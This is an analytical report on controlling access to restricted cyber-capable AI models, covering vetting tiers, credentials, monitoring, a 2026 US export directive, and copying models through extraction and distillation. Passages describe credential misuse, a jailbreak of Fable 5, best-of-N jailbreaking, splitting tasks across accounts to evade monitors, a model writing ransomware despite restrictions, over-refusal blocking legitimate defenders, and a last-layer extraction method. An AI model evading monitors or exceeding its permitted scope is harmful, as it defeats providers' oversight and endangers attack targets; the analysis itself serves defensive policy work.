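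The signatories wanted a tool back, which gave them a reason to play down its dangers, but they use such models in their work and named specific alternatives. Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) lists GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models and a Chinese model, Kimi 2.7, among the alternatives. The signatories were referring to Fable's ability to write a proof of concept, which is code demonstrating that someone could exploit a flaw. The letter's organiser, former Facebook security chief Alex Stamos, weakened the broader claim by telling Axios that only Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview could turn these demonstrations into fully autonomous attack chains.

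Sceptics often cite *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, in which the security company AISLE reported that small, cheap models could reproduce much of the analysis that Anthropic had used to show off Mythos. AISLE works on AI security tools, and it acknowledged that its researchers had first isolated the relevant code for the models. An Effective Altruism Forum essay, *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, adds that the models were given a description of the flaw to look for and other hints. An attacker facing millions of lines of unfamiliar code has no such help, and much of the work is finding where to look.

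So the letter's argument holds for examining a piece of code but is less convincing for complete attacks. Even on complete attacks, GPT-5.5 soon joined Mythos Preview, and AISI counts both models' gains in April among the largest it has seen. The hobbyists had access to Mythos around the time it was most valuable.

### After Mythos Preview

By August, four closed models on public release had also solved The Last Ones in tests with their developers' safeguards off, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The best of them succeeded in seven of ten attempts. Kimi K3, a Chinese model released on 16 July, solved the network once in ten attempts, and its safeguards didn't stop it from trying. Its developer, Moonshot AI, planned to publish the weights by 27 July,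 after which nobody would need a login to use the model.

Kimi K3 was still weaker than Mythos Preview, completing 17 steps on average against Mythos's 22. In a separate test of 41 flaws in the Chrome browser's code, it never managed to run code of its choosing on the target, while the strongest models did so for 20 flaws on average. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier, down from six to ten through most of 2025. At that pace, an open model would match Mythos Preview between August and November 2026, though AISI warned that its results did not predict whether open models would repeat the April jump. Even so, the delay from secrecy looks more like months than years.

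AISI's hardest network, Zero Energy, has stronger security than The Last Ones and no route that its designers deliberately left open. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in every completed run, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and an estimated $50 of computing, although a setup error gave the model a head start and no security team was watching, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) noted.

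In April, a login to Mythos Preview gave an outsider a model well ahead of what the public could use. In December, the public can use a stronger model, GPT-6.2 Astra, but only with safeguards on. AISI tested it with them off. Much of what a vetted account now adds is permission to use the model's full abilities. Stealing such an account is therefore partly a way around the safeguards, so checks on people have to protect the safeguards as well as the model.

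It is less certain how much outsiders' access contributes to real attacks. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that, as late as September, there had been no rise in attacks comparable to the record rate at which software makers were issuing patches. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that in early November experts had still not seen exploitation rise in line with the number of flaws discovered, though the NCSC expected it to. Three weeks later, the agency said it had seen a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Both can be true, because attackers can use AI without exploiting newly discovered flaws. The NCSC found that none of the weaknesses in these attacks were new, and that ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

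The attacks the NCSC describes ran on cheap open models or on access from illegal resellers, and succeeded against organisations that had neglected basic security. This is evidence that criminals have not been waiting for access to Mythos. A restricted model would make the most difference against better-defended targets. For those, Schneier (2026), in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, expects the technology to favour defenders if they can write patches and get them to users quickly. Dave Chismon of the NCSC expects attackers to gain more in the short term, because automated defences aren't yet reliable enough to use as freely as automated attacks. If Chismon is right, an outsider who intends harm gets more from a few weeks of early access than a defender does.

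## Deciding who may use a model and checking that it is them

A provider that restricts a model has to choose its users, verify their identities, and give them credentials that other people can't easily use. It then has to limit what each user can do, watch for misuse and sometimes revoke access. Doing one of these well doesn't make up for neglecting another. The hobbyists who reached Claude Mythos Preview in April used a contractor's genuine credentials, and even perfect vetting of the contractor wouldn't have shown Anthropic that other people were using them.

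### Choosing who is eligible

Anthropic first chose its users by hand, through Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that the organisations that joined in June were selected because a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic. For most partners, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The new partners included power, water and healthcare companies, and suppliers whose code many other organisations use. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, also received access. Each new partner had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before starting.

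A hand-picked list keeps out strangers, but it can't grow very large. In the same announcement, Anthropic wrote that "hundreds of thousands" of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. Glasswing had roughly 200 members in June, at most about 0.1% of that number.

So both leading developers now also take applications. OpenAI opened Trusted Access for Cyber in February with automated identity checks and later added tiers for people willing to do more to prove that they were defenders, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. The programme is now part of a product line called Daybreak. Anthropic's equivalent is its Cyber Verification Program, which it extended to its Mythos models in October. Anthropic also still runs Glasswing, which it is expanding with the US government for operators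 of critical infrastructure.

The table lists the main entry requirements as of early December 2026. A red team is a group that attacks a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses before criminals do.

| Programme and tier | Who may apply | Intended work | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Photo ID or business details; multi-factor login; API keys that last at most seven days |
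| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorised attacks, writing exploits | Proof of a testing record; background checks; company-controlled devices; login that resists phishing |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations that test critical systems | Authorised attacks on systems such as power grids and bank transfers | All the Red Team security controls, plus single sign-on, malware protection and a review involving the US government |
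| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Organisations and adults applying for themselves | Defensive work, including checking code and patches | Identity or organisation check; for individuals, a paid plan and a physical security key |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Authorised attacks and vulnerability research | Separate approval and stronger verification; GPT-6 Cyber needs a further approval |

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out what counts as a testing record. An established testing firm can show an industry accreditation or a recent credit for discovering a publicly catalogued flaw. A smaller firm needs a business registration at least a year old, two testers with recognised certificates, public information about its services, and a client reference or similar document from the past year. These documents show skill and history, which a criminal would struggle to fake quickly.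 But a spy agency could acquire both by setting up a real company, hiring qualified testers and waiting a year.

### Proving identity

An individual applying to Anthropic must have a physical passport, driving licence or other government photo ID, and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation also gives its legal name, address and registration number. These checks make it harder to apply with a scan of somebody else's passport, or to return under a new name after a ban, but they can't stop a real person from applying on someone else's behalf.

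Verifying a company also reveals little about the people who work there. The analyst Avivah Litan told IT Brew (2025) that an early version of OpenAI's check verified organisations, not each user. Anthropic requires background checks in its upper tiers, which the customer carries out and vouches for. OpenAI lets an organisation's administrators choose which employees get access. Both providers rely on the customer to know its own staff.

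The checks in April were weaker. Helton (2026), a security practitioner, describes in *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* receiving Anthropic's approval a few days after registering. The approval excluded writing ransomware, but Claude Opus 4.7 wrote some anyway. Helton aptly compares the programme with the "know your customer" rules for banks, which must verify customers' identities, learn their normal activity, and examine riskier customers more closely. Anthropic has since added tiers and security requirements, but nobody outside the company has published a test of whether impostors can get through them.

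Verification errors also hurt genuine users. In August, OpenAI corrected a fault in its verification process and removed access from some individual Daybreak Blue accounts. It apologised and told the owners to reapply, but did not promise to restore their access. At the time, applicants who failed verification could not retry or appeal. OpenAI says in its application form, *Request Daybreak Access*, that the measures "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse".

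### Credentials, devices and networks

Once a provider has approved someone, it needs to recognise them on every later request. An ordinary API key does this badly because it works for anyone who has it, and owners often don't cancel leaked keys.

Expiry limits how long a thief can use a leaked key, even if nobody notices the leak. If a seven-day key leaks at a random moment before it expires, the thief has three and a half days on average, compared with thirty minutes for a one-hour key. Anthropic's lowest tier currently allows only keys that expire within seven days, and from 15 December it will allow no static or long-lived keys. The two higher tiers already require customers to switch API keys off.

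Anthropic recommends replacing long-lived API keys with workload identity federation. The customer's program proves its identity to the customer's own login system, which issues a signed statement. The program exchanges the statement for a short-lived token and uses that to reach the model. Programmers then have no lasting secret to publish by mistake. However, an intruder who controls the machine running the program can still request new tokens for as long as the break-in lasts.

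People need something different, because they log in through a browser and criminals can trick them into typing a password and a code from their phone into a fake login page. A hardware security key prevents this because it keeps a secret inside a small physical device and works only with the genuine site. OpenAI requires one from individuals in Daybreak, and doesn't accept a software key that synchronises between devices. OpenAI also turns off passwords, texted codes and ordinary email recovery for these accounts, since a thief could use them to get around the hardware key. A user who loses every key may never get the account back. OpenAI moved the deadline for existing users from 1 September to 1 October. Even with a hardware key, malware on the user's computer can hijack a session after a genuine login.

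A provider can also limit where a credential works. OpenAI accepts API requests for GPT-6 Cyber only from network addresses on an approved list, so a stolen key doesn't work from any other address. Such a check would probably have stopped the April hobbyists unless they had sent their requests through a computer on an approved network. Anthropic asks customers in its upper tiers to use devices that the organisation controls and to restrict outgoing connections. Neither measure offers much protection against an attacker who is already inside the customer's network, because that attacker's requests come from the customer's own network.

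Many of these conditions rely on the customer's word. Anthropic asks customers to "attest" that they have the controls, but a customer may attest in good faith to a control that its IT department has already switched off. OpenAI says that it verifies the required setup before an organisation can use GPT-6 Cyber, which is a stronger check, though the setup can change afterwards.

### Limiting what each user can do

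The tiers also limit how much an impostor gains. For the August launch, OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reported an internal test of how often models would carry out advanced attack requests, such as bypassing a login or chaining several flaws together. The general model GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with its ordinary safeguards and 2.0% with Daybreak Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, available only through Daybreak Red, completed 95.0%. For these requests, a thief would therefore gain far more from a Red account than from a Blue one, which adds almost nothing to ordinary access. But Blue removes the filters outside the model, so it could help a thief more with less extreme requests.

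Neither company switches on the extra abilities for a whole large organisation by default. With OpenAI, an administrator enables them for particular people or projects, and a user of the Codex programming app must then turn them on before making a request. Anthropic caps each organisation's approved users at 75 for Red Team Access and 25 for Specialized Access. If an organisation exceeds its cap, all its workspaces lose the special access until it removes someone.

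The caps stop a customer from quietly giving access to its whole workforce, but a leak is still likely when many organisations have access. With the invented 0.1% yearly chance of a leak per person used earlier, the yearly chance of at least one leak is 2.5% for 25 users and 7% for 75. For a hundred organisations with 75 users each, a leak is almost certain.

A provider can go further and withhold direct use of the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that users who can steer a model themselves pose the greatest danger, and that those who receive a fixed product, such as a patch, pose much less. The company's Claude Security service runs Mythos 5 over a customer's code and returns a list of flaws with suggested repairs, but the customer can't ask Mythos to write an attack. This seems to suit a hospital that wants its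 software fixed. It is less safe for widely used open-source code, because anyone can copy the code into their own project, and a description of a serious flaw gives an attacker much of what they need.

### Monitoring and customers' privacy

Someone who gets past all these checks may still be caught by how they use the model. A filter that checks one request at a time misses a great deal. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request in the hope that one will work. These attempts stand out only when viewed together. A careful attacker can also split a job into innocent-looking tasks and spread them over several accounts.

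This is why Anthropic introduced 30-day storage in June with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Many businesses had chosen its service with zero data retention, under which the provider discards each request and answer once it has replied. The conflict had already kept some defenders out of the verification programme, which in April, according to Anthropic's *Cyber Use Case*, wasn't open to organisations with zero retention.

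By default, no Anthropic employee can read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open them in controlled cases, such as when an automated system flags possible harm, and a tamper-proof log records each time they do. These precautions are sensible but not enough for a bank, which laws and contracts may forbid from letting outsiders see certain documents at all. Law firms with privileged papers and drug companies with safety reports have similar problems.

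Anthropic announced a compromise on 1 September, after what Willing (2026) describes in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* as pushback from enterprise customers. Under the design described in Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, automated systems examine a rolling window of a customer's traffic for signs of serious misuse, including stolen logins and attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons. The customer can store the data in its own cloud account, under its own encryption keys. Alerts go to the customer, and no Anthropic employee has to look at them.

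"Zero data retention" therefore has a special meaning here. Somebody still stores the traffic, but it isn't Anthropic.

This may be an improvement when a login is stolen. The customer's security team can ask an employee in person whether they spent Sunday night searching for flaws in a payment system, which Anthropic can't do. But Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that the customer must now staff the alert queue, and a small firm may have nobody to read it at night.

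The arrangement is much weaker against a dishonest customer. If the organisation is misusing the model, or the culprit works on its security team, the alert goes to the people it is about. An attacker with stolen logins from ten companies would also be harder to catch, unless the automated systems can link activity across all ten. Anthropic promises monitoring across accounts, but doesn't explain in its announcement whether that includes accounts at different companies that each hold their own data and keys.

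The compromise has also been slow to arrive. In early December, Anthropic's technical documentation listed it as available with some features switched off, while the help pages for its verification programme still said general availability was to come. In the meantime, Anthropic's *Covered Models* says that eligible customers may use Fable with zero retention for their internal work. Filters still check their individual requests, but Anthropic has given up much of its ability to notice slow, scattered misuse. OpenAI has announced Private Safety Processing, its own system for monitoring without keeping customers' text, so Anthropic isn't the only provider to find that large customers won't accept ordinary storage.

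### Withdrawing access

When monitoring finds a problem, the provider can close the account. OpenAI may suspend a Trusted Access customer without a refund, and it requires customers to report suspected misuse of their credentials immediately. Customers must also cover third parties' costs from any use that breaches the terms, without the usual limit on liability. This gives companies a reason to protect their logins, although it may also make an embarrassed manager slower to report a leak.

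A provider can easily close one account, but it is hard to remove every user who has a characteristic the provider never recorded, as Anthropic discovered in June.

### The directive of 12 June 2026

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), a letter from the US Commerce Department on 12 June ordered the company to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of the jailbreak of Fable 5 described earlier.

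The department used its power over exports. US law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's home country, so giving a programmer in Seattle with an Indian passport access to a controlled model could count as an export to India. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's analysis, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, calls the department's action the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

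The order took effect at once. Because Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, it shut both models down for everyone, leaving Opus 4.8 and its other models running. Some organisations kept access to Mythos Preview, the older version. *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that they included the American companies Dragos and Cisco, while the European agency ENISA lost its access. Constantin concludes that the export rule, not merit, decided who stayed. That is plausible, but the rule as Anthropic described it concerned people and named only the two newer models. Cisco employs many foreigners, so keeping an American company and dropping a European agency sorts people by nationality only roughly at best.

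In late June the government let a small group of American cybersecurity firms use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June it withdrew the controls entirely, in a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, to Anthropic's chief compute officer, Tom Brown. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) gives the terms from a copy of the letter that Reuters saw. Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and deal with them, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. The Commerce Department could reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Bove (2026) calls the result a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

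The administration argued that foreign military or intelligence agencies might misuse the models. On the day the controls ended, CIA director John Ratcliffe compared the most advanced models to nuclear weapons. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher quoted in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026), thought Anthropic had brought the order on itself by advertising how dangerous its product was: "eventually a government takes you at your word". Girnus also noted that earlier attempts to control software exports, such as encryption in the 1990s, had mostly failed.

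Anthropic disputed the danger of the jailbreak and objected to the procedure. It accepted that a government should be able to block an unsafe release, but wanted a fair process set out in law. The security experts who signed the June letter also asked for access to be restored. Dean Ball, a former adviser to the same administration, called the order "simply cartoonish" because the government was willing to sell advanced AI chips to China while barring Britons from American models. The AI critic Gary Marcus expected the order to drive Chinese-born researchers home. Others suspected that the order was revenge. In February the president had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused the Pentagon's contract terms, and in March the Pentagon had declared it a supply chain risk.

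The motive is hard to judge from outside, but the order was poorly suited to its reported purposes. A jailbreak works just as well for an American as for a foreigner, and a foreign agent using an American's login would pass a nationality check. An emergency shutdown might have made sense if officials had secret evidence that a hostile state was using the models at the time, but they have published none. The reported terms for ending the controls covered security and reporting misuse, but not checking nationality. The nationality rule probably came from export law because that was the power the department had available.

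### Enforcing a rule about who someone is

Anthropic couldn't have complied using only its existing records. A card number or an internet address may suggest where somebody is, but sorting by location would misclassify a German on holiday in Florida and an American living in Berlin. An API key identifies a company's account, not the nationality of the employee using it. Greenberg Traurig adds that many requests come from software tools and automated agents built into a customer's systems, so the provider would need to know whose work each request was for.

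The order also made no allowance for mistakes. If 100 million foreigners had used the models and Anthropic could have built a check overnight that caught 99% of them, a million would still have got through, and each one's access would have violated the order. A provider that can't identify people perfectly can be sure of obeying such an order only by shutting everyone out.

The current programmes wouldn't solve this. Anthropic now asks individual applicants for government ID, but it accepts driving licences, which usually don't show citizenship. For organisations it checks the business, and its published requirements don't include the nationality of staff. If the same order were issued again, Anthropic could perhaps maintain access for a few individuals who had shown an American passport. It would have to cut off most of the others or ask their employers to sort them by nationality, which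 would take far longer than an evening.

A provider could collect everyone's nationality in advance, but it would then hold a large store of passports worth stealing, and it would still depend on employers to say who was using the model. According to Sobhan, some European lawmakers called Washington's power to switch off the models a "kill switch" and a reason for Europe to have its own models.

### Defenders left outside

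Tight vetting can shut out legitimate users, a harm that is easy to miss because people who are refused access don't show up in the record of attacks. Helton first ran into Anthropic's restrictions after asking Claude about new configuration options in a common programming tool. OpenAI admits that its safeguards can block legitimate defensive work. A defender sometimes has to write an attack to find out whether a flaw is real, and the request alone doesn't show why someone wants one.

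The application process favours large, established organisations. Independent researchers and people who hunt for bugs in return for rewards can apply only for the lowest tier at either company, and a new testing firm may have to wait until it is a year old. Anthropic aims to answer Defense applications in two days and Red Team applications in two weeks, which is a long time during an attack, and high demand means Red Team applications now take even longer. Criminals often break into small organisations with weak security, which may have nobody who could fill in the form.

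One partial remedy is for a small hospital to hire a security firm that uses the model on its behalf. Anthropic accepts applications for such services as long as customers see only finished work that the firm's staff have reviewed. Another is that when vendors in Glasswing repair shared software, they also protect customers who have never heard of the programme.

Vetting should be stricter when an impostor could do more harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100,000 genuine defenders and 100 attackers apply. A loose check admits 95% of the defenders and 5% of the attackers, while a strict one admits 70% and 1%. The strict check keeps out four more attackers but also 25,000 more defenders, or 6,250 defenders for each attacker. Real vetting involves the same kind of tradeoff. Excluding so many defenders could be justified for a model that helps its users attack power grids but would be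 absurd for one that mostly reviews code, which is a good argument for having tiers of access.

Refusing someone access also matters less as other models catch up. An attacker or defender who is refused can use an open-weight model instead, which may be only months behind the restricted one. But the defender goes without the restricted model during those months, when it would have been most useful.

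## Copying a model through its answers

One possible reason open-weight models are only months behind is that some of their developers train them on closed models' answers. Vetting and secure logins control who can question a model, but the provider cannot control what customers do with the answers.

**Model extraction** means recovering a model's parameters or behaviour from its answers alone. Exact extraction is the attempt to recover the parameters, which are the numbers in the weights file. If it succeeded completely, the copy would give the same output as the original for every input. Distillation copies the behaviour into a model with its own weights and perhaps a different architecture. Researchers using exact extraction have recovered only small pieces of commercial language models, while companies have built whole products with distillation.

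### Solving for the weights

Florian Tramèr and colleagues drew attention to exact extraction in 2016, with attacks on the simple classifiers that Amazon and a company called BigML then offered through APIs. Suppose that a bank's classifier multiplies an applicant's income x₁ by one weight and debt x₂ by another, adds a constant, and converts the total into a probability p that the applicant will repay. The usual conversion is easy to reverse:

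ln(p / (1 − p)) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b

Anyone who submits an application and sees p therefore gets one linear equation with three unknowns, w₁, w₂ and b. Three suitably different applications give enough equations to solve for all three unknowns and recover the bank's exact classifier. A classifier with 100 inputs would take 101 applications. If the bank returned only "yes" or "no", each answer would reveal much less, but Tramèr's team showed that extraction could still work with more queries.

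A large language model has billions of weights in many layers, with nonlinear operations between the layers, so nobody can write such simple equations for the whole model. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), including Tramèr, avoided this problem by attacking only the last layer.

Before its last layer, a model has turned the text so far into a list of h numbers called the hidden vector, where h is the model's width. The last layer multiplies this vector by a fixed matrix W to give one score for every token in the model's vocabulary, and the model turns these scores into probabilities for the next token. The vocabulary is much larger than the width. Meta's LLaMA models, for example, had 32,000 tokens and widths between 4,096 and 8,192. A few thousand numbers therefore determine all 32,000 scores, so the scores can't all vary independently.

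A toy model with three hidden dimensions and five tokens shows why this reveals the width. If the hidden numbers are a, b and c, the matrix might produce the scores a, b, c, a + b and b + c.

| Prompt | Hidden vector (secret) | Scores (visible) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, 2) | (1, 0, 2, 1, 2) |
| 2 | (0, 1, 1) | (0, 1, 1, 1, 2) |
| 3 | (1, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 0, 2, 1) |
| 4 | (1, 0, 5) | (1, 0, 5, 1, 5) |

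An outsider who sees only the scores can check that none of the first three lists is a mixture of the other two. The fourth list is twice the first plus the second minus the third, and every later list will also be some mixture of the first three. Each list contains five numbers, but the lists span only three dimensions, so the model's width is three.

In general, the outsider puts the score lists side by side as the columns of a matrix Q. Then Q = W·H, where the columns of H are the hidden vectors, and the rank of Q (its number of independent columns) can't be greater than h. With enough varied prompts, it will almost always equal h. Rounding makes real score lists look slightly independent even when they aren't, so the team looked for the point where additional dimensions suddenly became negligible. For Pythia-1.4B, an open model with a width of 2,048, this gave 2,047. The method came within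 one of the true width for five of six open models. The exception was the small version of GPT-2, which has 768 dimensions but effectively uses 757, the number the attack found.

From the same lists, the outsider can also recover W, but only multiplied by some unknown h × h matrix. In the toy model, for example, doubling the first column of W and halving the first hidden number would leave every score unchanged, so the outsider could not tell which version had produced the answers.

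Commercial APIs didn't return complete score lists. OpenAI's gave the log-probabilities of the five most likely tokens, but let customers raise or lower the scores of tokens they chose. The team could reconstruct the missing scores by combining these two features over many queries. OpenAI permitted tests on five of its models.

| OpenAI model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of the last layer |
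|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed all five widths and asked the team not to publish the two for GPT-3.5. To protect the weights, the researchers extracted the last layer only from ada and babbage, then deleted the data.

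OpenAI and Google then changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive. The paper suggested, among other defenses, stopping customers from adjusting scores and viewing log-probabilities in the same request, which would make the attack about ten times as expensive. Hiding log-probabilities altogether wouldn't stop the attack if customers could still adjust scores, because they could work out the scores from which token the model chose. The best version of that attack needed 3.7 queries per score, whereas one query had previously revealed four scores.

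The stolen layer is a small part of a model. In the largest LLaMA model the team tested, it has about 262 million (32,000 × 8,192) of the 65 billion weights, or 0.4%. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to reach the other layers and no immediate practical use for this one. *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model* (2024) lists other components that researchers had taken by then, such as prompts and the rule a service uses to choose tokens from the scores. These pieces are not enough to run a model, and someone who wants all the weights still has to steal the file.

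### How distillation transfers ability

A language model learns by predicting the next token in a text and adjusting its weights when it gets the token wrong. In distillation, a stronger model, called the teacher, writes the text. The student model trains on the teacher's answers until it tends to answer similar questions the same way, including ones that weren't in the training data.

Developers routinely do this to their own models, because a small student costs less to run. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that leading developers set up, distinguishes this authorised use from adversarial distillation, which the teacher's owner hasn't agreed to.

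The student is usually a capable model already, and the teacher saves the student's developer much of the work of finding good solutions. A student that solves a difficult programming task once in a thousand attempts needs a lot of practice to produce a solution worth learning from, while a teacher can supply a correct one straight away. A teacher can also help without supplying solutions. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a rubric, which let Claude's judgment steer another model's training. Labs can also have a teacher write tens of thousands of practice tasks.

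A model is easier to copy when its reasoning is visible. Suppose the answer to a maths problem is 17. A student model that sees only "17" learns almost nothing about how to get there. If it also sees 2,000 tokens of working, it has 2,000 more predictions to learn from, including the teacher's mistakes and corrections. DeepSeek showed how well this works with its own R1 model in January 2025. *The Trace Is the Teacher* (TheSequence, 2026) describes how the company generated about 800,000 worked solutions and trained smaller Qwen and Llama models on them. The small models became much better at mathematics and programming without reinforcement learning, the expensive trial-and-error training that had taught R1 to reason.

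*OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that in OpenAI's tests, student models trained on exact reasoning did better at coding and defensive security work than those trained on summaries. This is why OpenAI's API offers customers summaries of its models' reasoning and hides the original.

A distilled copy doesn't contain the teacher's weights, and it will usually be worse than the teacher at tasks that few training examples covered or that are too hard for a smaller network. It also lacks the teacher's safeguards, unless its developer includes refusals in the training data or adds safeguards later.

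Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that, in the company's own experiments, distillation helped a student model towards dangerous abilities in biology and cybersecurity even when the exchanges contained little about either subject, because better general reasoning helps with almost everything. Anthropic has a commercial interest in making distillation look dangerous, but the result fits what developers see when they train models to reason. If the result is right, a provider can't make copying safe by refusing dangerous questions.

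Copying through answers also matters for limited releases. Anthropic had seen no attempts to distil Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which the public can't use. But one distillation case involved a model of that class, apparently Fable, which has the same weights as Mythos. Someone who collects ordinary programming answers from Fable therefore learns from the same underlying reasoning that Anthropic restricts in Mythos.

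### The campaigns of 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. Anthropic attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the companies used proxy services, which resell access from large pools of accounts. One such network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

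None of the three had responded publicly when TechInformed reported the accusations. Lichtenberg (2026) placed the accusations in a long-running debate over what separates fraud from standard industry practice. Anthropic's position in that debate was awkward because it had agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright suit from authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries.

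The US government took up the issue in an April memo from Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. On 8 September the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published a joint advisory. It named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI and, according to MeriTalk, accused them of extracting billions of tokens over millions of interactions since at least late 2024. The targets were versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that the advisory also lists which models each company targeted and how it disguised its requests.

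Anthropic reported much larger figures the same month. It had found further campaigns by seven Chinese labs and attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone, over nine times the February total for all three companies. Alibaba's operation peaked at nearly 3 million requests a day. A fixed instruction in each request made Claude write out its reasoning before answering. Anthropic says Alibaba used the results to train versions 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 of its Qwen models.

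According to Anthropic, Moonshot sometimes used Claude to answer users who thought they were using its Kimi model, and kept the exchanges for training. DeepSeek, Xiaomi and Moonshot also fed their users' conversations into Claude. Some of these conversations contained names, email addresses and company data, so the practice also harmed the privacy of customers who had never dealt with Anthropic.

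The evidence is strongest on volume, since a provider can count the requests it receives. It is harder to show who sent them. Anthropic says that request metadata matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff and led to particular researchers at DeepSeek. It also says that other companies saw some of the same activity on their own services. Outsiders can't check these claims. Showing how much a released model learned from the answers is harder still, because the copier holds the training data.

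### How much of the gap it explains

In the September advisory, according to CyberScoop, the agencies took the scale of distillation campaigns since 2024 as a sign that distillation is a critical part of China's AI industrial policy. Even if they are right, that doesn't show that distillation explains most of what Chinese companies have achieved, although the advisory makes it sound central to China's success.

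Dmitri Alperovitch, chair of the Silverado Policy Accelerator, a Washington think tank, made a more limited claim, quoted by Just Security, that theft through distillation is "part of the reason" for the rapid progress of Chinese models. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), published by CNAS, another Washington think tank, treats such theft as one response to China's shortage of computing power, along with smuggling chips and using foreign machines over the internet.

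Judging by the published numbers, distilling Claude seems to have made only a modest contribution at DeepSeek. Its 150,000 exchanges with Claude are less than a fifth of the 800,000 solutions it generated with R1 for its own small models. DeepSeek may have taken more from OpenAI, as David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, alleged when R1 came out. Alibaba's 151 million exchanges could have contributed far more to Qwen. Measuring the contribution would require training the same model with and without the copied answers, and only the Chinese companies could do that for their own models.

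Anthropic argues that export controls on chips remain worthwhile because Chinese progress in AI depends "in significant part" on American models, and distilling them at this scale takes advanced chips. The company supported those controls before it made this argument, but the reasoning is plausible, since a lab needs computing power to train a student model however good the examples are.

In the memo described in Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), Kratsios doubted that the copied abilities would last and linked this to improvements in detecting and limiting distillation. Better detection could cut off the supply of answers for the next model, but it can't remove what an existing model has already learned.

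### Legal status

Anthropic calls distillation a legitimate training method, but in February it complained that the three companies had broken its terms of service and its rules on which regions it serves. A customer who breaks those terms breaches a contract, but the contract is hard to enforce against someone who works for a company in China under a false identity. A lab that buys saved conversations from a reseller may never have agreed to the contract.

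Other areas of American law fit distillation poorly. Copyright protects only works with human authors, so most of a model's answers are unprotected. Trade secret law allows people to work out how a product they obtained honestly was made, but not to obtain a secret by deception. A provider would also have to persuade a court that answers it sells to the public reveal something secret. These arguments remain largely untested in distillation cases.

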